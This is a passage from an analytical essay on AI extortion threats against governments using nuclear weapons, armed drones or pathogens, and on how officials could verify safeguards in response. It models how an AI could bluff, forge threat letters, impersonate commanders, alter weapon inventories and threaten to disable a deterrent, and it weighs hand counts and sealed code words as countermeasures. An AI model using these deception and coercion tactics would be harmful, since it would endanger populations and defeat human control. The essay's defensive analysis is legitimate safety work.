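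Designers can add other cut-offs. One is a switch in the firing circuit that only a person can close, wired so that it doesn't pass through the computer. This would apply Bellovin's principle of blocking the one path that every detonation must take. Storing ammunition apart from the machines, under guards who don't take orders from the same network, would bring back something like nuclear custody. Cutting the radio link would stop an AI that was steering from a distance, but not one running on the machine itself.

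Each of these cut-offs makes the force slower, and speed is one of the main reasons for automating it. The always/never dilemma is therefore harder here, because a drone that has to wait for someone to close a switch may lose to one that doesn't. Robots that load and recharge other robots would remove people from those steps too. Most armed drones still depend on people to arm and launch them, so governments can decide which cut-offs to keep before they have large forces without those cut-offs.

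### Why a pathogen is a poor bargaining tool

A contagious disease wouldn't spare people who gave in to the AI's demands, and it could kill the AI's own helpers. It could also spread to countries the AI had no conflict with, giving their governments a reason to join the search for the AI. An AI might avoid these problems with a pathogen that has a secret countermeasure, as in Shulman's scenario, but the pathogen and the countermeasure would both have to work as intended the first time they were used on a large scale.

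Such a threat is also hard to prove. Sending a sample would give government scientists a start on tests and vaccines, and releasing the pathogen would use up the threat. An AI could claim to have caused a natural outbreak, and officials might take weeks to find out whether it had. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, in work listed by Homeland Security Newswire, finds that the United States is still not fully ready to determine who is responsible for a biological attack. This uncertainty helps a bluffer at first, but it also makes it harder for an AI with a real weapon to prove it isn't bluffing.

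Calling off the threat is harder still. An extortionist who hands over a warhead can no longer detonate it in a city, but one who hands over a vial may still have other vials or the file from which someone could make more. If the pathogen is already spreading, nobody can recall it.

In the inequality from the first section, q × (c_refuse − c_comply) × L > D, doubt about whether the weapon exists lowers q, and doubt about whether the AI can call off the attack raises c_comply. Suppose that for a nuclear threat q is 0.3, c_refuse is 0.6 and c_comply is 0.1, so the left side is 0.15 × L. For a biological threat with the same c_refuse, but a q of 0.1 and a c_comply of 0.4, the left side is 0.02 × L. If the two attacks would do equal damage, the nuclear threat could support a demand 7.5 times as large. But a pandemic could do far more than 7.5 times the damage of one bomb, and the biological threat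 could then support the larger demand.

An extortionist could avoid some of these faults by choosing an agent that doesn't spread from person to person, such as anthrax. Anthrax harms mainly the people exposed to it, and an attacker can stop by not releasing any more. But L would be much smaller unless the AI's helpers produced and spread a large amount, which would require equipment and people, the same need that makes chemical weapons difficult.

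Governments can also reduce L itself, which they can hardly do for a nuclear explosion in a city. Gronvall wants more money for vaccine research and hospital preparedness, for both natural and deliberate pandemics. If a country could identify a new pathogen within days and protect most of its people within months, an AI would have less to threaten it with, even if every DNA supplier missed the order.

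## Checking and using the safeguards while a threat is running

Locks, guards and isolated networks help against a bluff only if officials can confirm before the deadline that these safeguards have held. Traditional ways of judging a threat rely heavily on what its author writes, which an AI can fake. Physical checks are much harder to fake but slower. Some emergency measures that protect a weapon also stop its owner from using it.

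### How officials have judged threats

NEST needed a way to decide which threats warranted a search. The Black Vault's *Using Stylistic Analysis to Assess Threat Messages, October 1985* reproduces the background to a project that the Department of Energy and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission funded in 1977. The project brought together specialists from two weapons laboratories, the Syracuse Research Corporation and RAND. Their assessments became the basis for deciding whether to send a team and for the team's initial guidance once it had deployed.

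TIME's *Nuclear Ninjas* describes a computer at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory that held thousands of pages of public writing about nuclear weapons, including press clippings, scientific papers and passages from spy novels. Scientists could compare a threat letter with this collection to tell whether its writer understood the subject or had copied from a thriller.

Other specialists studied the wording of threats. *Threat Analysis* (Miron and Douglas, 1979) explains how to find clues in a message to its author's origins, background and psychology, as Miron did in the Wilmington case. *Using Computerized Text Analysis to Assess Threatening Communications and Behavior* (Chung and Pennebaker, 2011) argues that an assessor must consider the threatener's actions, thoughts and emotions as well as the words, and also the recipient's situation. An extortionist who never collects his ransom, like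 the one who threatened New York in 1975, gives officials some reason to doubt the rest of his story.

Officials can also check whether anything is missing. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Threat Assessment* says the agency has worked with the FBI and the Department of Energy to judge whether offers to sell nuclear material were credible.

These methods saved NEST many trips. Richelson notes that a response was often judged unnecessary after the first assessment. TIME reports that NEST mobilised for about 30 of the 110 threats it had evaluated, while Richelson counts about a dozen deployments. TIME's figure may include teams that prepared to leave but never did.

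### What an AI can fake

An AI trained on the public literature could write a technically sound letter without copying a sentence. If nine in ten people with a real bomb could write such a letter, but only one in ten hoaxers could, receiving one would raise q, the chance that the extortionist has a working weapon, from 0.05 to about 0.32. If AI lets nine in ten hoaxers write one as well, q stays at 0.05. A well-informed letter would then be little evidence of a working weapon, though a badly informed one would still suggest a hoax.

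Wording is harder to fake completely. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) concludes that language models make it much easier to disguise a style or imitate someone else's, but that the texts they produce seem to carry detectable signatures. It cites a study in which stories by people and by models fell into separate clusters even when the models were imitating particular authors. An analyst might well discover that a machine wrote a threat, but that wouldn't show whether the machine had a weapon, or even whether it was acting for itself, since a human extortionist could use the same software. Someone like Miron also couldn't infer the writer's job or home town from the prose, because a machine has neither.

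The government also has to worry about messages that appear to come from its own side. An AI could send a reassuring or alarming report in a base commander's name. Criminals have done something similar without AI. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) describes perpetrators who sent text messages in their victims' style to mislead investigators. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (2026) finds that these methods still work against models that were only prompted to imitate a person. But an officer who receives a report in the middle of the night is unlikely to run authorship software on it before acting.

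Behaviour can also mislead. Ellsberg listed "putting up forfeits", or arranging to lose something by backing down, among the ways to make a threat plausible. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that a state that bluffs about an automated launch system puts its reputation at stake, because people will doubt its next claim. But an AI that nobody can identify could start again under another name after a failed bluff. Schwartz and Horowitz also expect that it would be extremely hard to verify whether a state had automated its launches, since no state would want to share the code. An AI's claim to have set up an automatic attack would be hard to verify for the same reason, and it could work without being fully believable.

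An AI can't put a warhead back in an empty vault, or produce a sample of plutonium unless someone has given it access to plutonium. The best evidence about a threat is therefore the physical state of the weapons and material, provided that officials can check it without relying on equipment the AI might control.

### How much a clean check is worth

Let d be the chance that a check would reveal a real loss. If the check never reports a loss that hasn't happened, a clean result changes q to

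q × (1 − d) / (q × (1 − d) + 1 − q)

Suppose a government starts with q at 0.3 and orders people to count its warheads by hand. They might miss a loss if a thief had left a good dummy, so d is set at 0.95. A clean count then lowers q to 0.015 / 0.715, or about 0.02. If officials check only digital records, which would reveal a real loss 30 per cent of the time, a clean result lowers q to 0.21 / 0.91, or about 0.23. Yielding made sense in the opening example when q was above 0.2, so a clean hand count would justify refusing but a clean digital check would not. For a clean result to justify refusing, d must be at least 0.42.

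The figure for digital records is low because an AI behind a real theft would have a strong reason to alter them. Checking the same database again would add almost nothing, because an altered entry would look the same every time. A second count by hand, done by a different team, would add much more. If each team independently had a one in twenty chance of missing the loss, two clean counts would reduce q to about 0.001. The second count could matter in the version of the example where the attack was ten times as costly and the threshold was 0.02, since a single count leaves q very slightly above that threshold.

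Records that show a loss can be just as uninformative. If a bluffing AI were as likely to delete a warhead's entry from the inventory as a real thief was to reveal a theft by mistake, a missing entry would leave q at 0.3.

A clean hand count also rules out only the threat that the AI has one of the government's own warheads. Of the 0.3, perhaps 0.2 is the chance of that and 0.1 is the chance that the AI has a weapon from somewhere else. The count then leaves q at about 0.14. That is still below 0.2, but most of the remaining risk comes from a weapon that the government can't check for in its own vaults. If the threat is to launch a missile remotely, counting warheads hardly helps, and a search for malicious code that finds nothing is weak evidence that there is none.

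### Keeping the AI out of the check

A careful count is of limited use if the AI can change the result before it reaches the capital. If the AI had an even chance of replacing any report of a loss with a clean one, the effective d would fall from 0.95 to 0.475, and a clean report would leave q at about 0.18 instead of 0.02.

If each base keeps a paper list of its weapons and their seal numbers, and two people sign every change, the AI can't rewrite the list remotely. Inspectors can compare the seals with the list. An unbroken seal on a launch crew's authenticators is also good evidence that nobody has read that crew's codes, but the command centre holds matching secrets that need checking too. Paper records can still be wrong, as the schedule at Minot was, so the list is reliable only if staff routinely correct it.

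A courier could carry the result by hand, but one who has to drive to an airfield and fly across a country can't meet a one-hour deadline. Bases could instead borrow a method from the launch crews. Each base would hold a sealed card with one random word for "all present" and another for "something is missing", and headquarters would hold a matching card. An officer could then read out the right word over an ordinary telephone. An AI on the line could block the call, which would itself be a warning, but it couldn't guess the word.

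The last resort is for people who know each other to meet in person. The deceptions tried on the Arup employee and the student in Texas both happened on a screen, and neither would have been easy in person. A government could decide in advance which few officials would meet during a threat, and give each a deputy whom the others had met. It could also make sure that at least one person who can confirm the count works close enough to attend.

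### What the owner can do to the weapons

While some people check the safeguards, others can make the weapons harder to use. Governments publish few figures on how long these measures take, and the last column of this table is inferred from how each measure works.

| Measure | What it achieves | Time, where public | Reliance on networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recoding | Makes a stolen code worthless | Often a full day at a missile base, and days or weeks for submarines, to cancel a universal unlock code | Software manages the codes, but people bring them to the missiles |
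| Locking | Makes an unlocked weapon need its code again | Not public | Little if someone does it at the weapon |
| Disabling | Makes a weapon unusable until technicians rebuild it | Not public | Little if someone does it at the weapon |
| Moving weapons, or separating warheads from missiles | Takes them away from a known danger | Not public; Cold War crews needed hours just to move bombs from bunkers to aircraft | Orders, schedules and convoy communications |
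| Disconnecting | Cuts an intruder's live link | Minutes for a known cable, much longer to find an unknown one | None, though staff lose the link too |
| Searching | Finds a hidden device | Regional teams are ready in two to four hours; the search itself may take days | Maps, intelligence and communications |
| Rendering safe | Stops a device that searchers have found | Experts are on call at all hours; no response time is public | A link to specialists at the laboratories |

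Recoding is difficult while an AI may be watching. If the AI has got into the code management software, it could obtain new codes as soon as staff create them, and the owner would have spent a day replacing one compromised set with another. Disconnecting first and then generating codes on equipment that had never been online would be safer. But the AI would learn from the disconnection that the government had noticed it, and could bring the deadline forward.

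*Nuclear Emergency Support Team (NEST)/Radiological Assistance Program (RAP) Overview Briefing* (2024), from NNSA, the agency that maintains America's warheads, states that regional radiological search teams must be ready to leave within two hours during working hours and within four at other times. In 1986, the Los Angeles Times' *Secret Unit* reported that NEST's scientists could deploy within two hours. The figures are for different teams, but they suggest that better computers have done little to shorten the time people need to collect their equipment and set off.

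Finding the device takes longer. TIME describes how searchers divided a city into a grid and drove rented vans full of detectors along the wider roads. Up to 100 pairs went on foot, with detectors hidden in briefcases, student backpacks and beer coolers. Helicopters were little use over dense streets because a nuclear weapon gives off little radiation. The government has since moved some of these skills closer to likely targets. Under a programme that NNSA's *Nuclear Emergency Support Team (NEST)* calls "Capability Forward", FBI teams in American cities have the training and equipment to defeat a device themselves.

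A shortage of people may be a bigger problem than distance. The radiological programme has about 305 team members, enough for at most 38 standard teams of eight. An AI could send convincing threats to 40 cities in a morning. In 1996 NEST could have sent up to 600 people and 150 tons of equipment to one site, but none of its deployments had involved more than 45 people. Perkovich (2026), writing about threats between states, warns that people may stop preparing properly after inflated threats come to nothing, and that dismissing a threat without careful study can be disastrous. An AI that sent many false threats before a real one could exploit both mistakes.

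The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Emergency Support Team Capabilities*, an August 2026 order, gives NEST some independence from ordinary communications. It provides for a classified network, NESTNet, with equipment that teams can take into the field. A separate transport office may move responders, weapons and material within the continental United States. The order also lets NEST's director depart from normal procedures when lives or strategic interests require an immediate decision, as long as the director explains this in writing within 24 hours. This flexibility would help against a short deadline, but an AI impersonating the director could exploit it just as well, so people who receive an instruction to depart from procedure need a way to confirm who gave it.

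### Threatening to disarm the owner

Lockout and disablement are meant to stop unauthorized people from using a weapon, but either could also deprive the rightful owner of it. An AI could therefore threaten to prevent the owner's missiles from launching, instead of threatening to launch one. It might get wrong codes into the weapons with help from technicians, or through corrupted equipment that technicians connect to them. It might also fake a theft or a break-in so well that the owner locks, recodes or disables the weapons.

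Threatening to disable weapons has some advantages for an AI over threatening to launch them. Disrupting a system is easier than commanding it, so officials would find the threat easier to believe. A disabled weapon wouldn't endanger the AI's own computers. And the government could hardly fire a missile to prove the threat empty.

The value of such a threat depends mainly on when the AI makes it. Suppose that in a quiet period a rival has a one in a million chance of attacking on any day while the deterrent works, and a one in 100,000 chance while it doesn't. A week without the deterrent then adds about 63 in a million to the chance of an attack. If the attack would cost $10 trillion, the expected loss is about $630 million. During a serious crisis, the daily chances might be one in 1,000 with the deterrent and one in 100 without it. The same week would then add about 6 percentage points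 and the expected loss would be about $600 billion, so an AI that could wait would make its demand during a crisis.

These figures assume that the AI could disable everything. A country with bombers, submarines and land-based missiles would probably keep some of its deterrent, because the AI would have to affect several kinds of equipment in different places, and some submarines would be out of reach at sea. A smaller arsenal with one kind of missile and one supplier would be more vulnerable. A disarmed country is also in much less danger if its rival doesn't know, so the AI's main leverage might be its ability to tell the rival.

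NNSA treats this as part of the same problem as theft. Its *NEA CCAS Primer* (2026) presents the agency's cyber strategy as a way to affirm that the deterrent is credible and dependable, and calls for engineers to protect a weapon's integrity at every stage from design to retirement. For a lock, that would mean making it hard to trigger by mistake or from a distance, as well as hard to open. These aims can conflict, since a device that destroys itself at the slightest sign of tampering protects very well against thieves but is easy to trigger.

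### Always and never

This conflict is part of the always/never dilemma, which the political scientist Peter Feaver described in *Guarding the Guardians* (1992). For example, giving local commanders the codes helps a country retaliate after its capital is destroyed, but it also means that an unauthorised launch takes fewer people. Keeping the codes in the capital makes both the retaliation and the unauthorised launch harder.

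*Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability* (Arceneaux, 2023) argues that all leaders eventually have to delegate the ability to use nuclear weapons, because soldiers launch them. It therefore focuses on when leaders delegate, whereas Feaver's framework focused on whether they do. Under delegative control, commanders can use their weapons even in peacetime, usually without code locks. Under conditional control, leaders keep that ability to themselves until early in a crisis, when they assemble the weapons, remove the technical barriers and hand the weapons over. Under assertive control, leaders wait until late in the crisis and often store warheads apart from missiles. Arceneaux puts Russia and North Korea in the conditional group and China in the assertive one.

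An AI would face different obstacles under each type of control. A delegative system gives it many commanders to deceive or pressure and few codes to steal, but those commanders would stay armed even if it cut off the capital. Assertive control leaves fewer people worth approaching, but it makes the country depend on a few leaders and their communications, which helps an AI that wants to stop the country from using its deterrent. Conditional control might resist an AI fairly well in peacetime but badly a day into a crisis, because the owner would by then have removed some of the barriers. Arceneaux expects Russia to take off its code locks at about that point.

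The two kinds of threat also call for opposite responses. A government that fears an unauthorised launch should lock its weapons, separate them and return codes to central control. One that fears losing its deterrent should spread the weapons out and give commanders more freedom. An AI could make both threats at once, and acting on either would leave the government more exposed to the other. Besides lowering q, the hand count helps here because officials who know that every weapon is present and every seal intact have less need to make either change.

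### How a rival might read it

Emergency measures can look aggressive from outside, as the American strategist Albert Wohlstetter warned in 1958. According to Narang and Sagan's *The Fragile Balance of Terror* (2022), he wanted to protect America's forces from a surprise attack through greater alertness, dispersal and mobility, but accepted that these steps raised the risk of an unintended war. Narang and Sagan think the danger is worse for countries with small arsenals, which may fear that an enemy could destroy all their weapons at once and so feel pressure to use them before losing them.

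Arceneaux similarly writes, in discussing conditional control, that raising readiness early in a crisis may suggest hostile intentions. Rivals have some reason to read weapons movements as signals, because governments have used them that way. According to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Threats and Alerts*, President Truman authorised sending nuclear weapons components to Guam during the Korean War as a signal to China and the Soviet Union. This is indirect evidence about an extortion crisis, since Truman wanted his rivals to notice, whereas a government hiding its warheads from thieves might not.

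A rival that sees warheads leaving storage could reason much as officials do when they judge a threat. Suppose it had put the chance of an imminent attack at one in 1,000, and believes it would have a 90 per cent chance of seeing such a movement before an attack and a 1 per cent chance otherwise. It should now put the danger at about 8 per cent, some 80 times higher than before. An AI could prompt the movement with a single false report of a planned theft, without tampering with the rival's sensors.

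Some measures are less likely to alarm a rival than others. Staff can lock or recode a weapon where it stands, and satellites will detect little or nothing. Taking warheads off missiles makes a country less ready to attack, but the convoy that carries them away may look much like one bringing them. The government could explain what it was doing in a message that the AI couldn't forge and the rival would believe. But it would have to admit that some of its weapons were out of action, and a rival that believed this might be tempted to take advantage. That risk alone is reason for a government to count its weapons first and move them only if the count reveals a problem.
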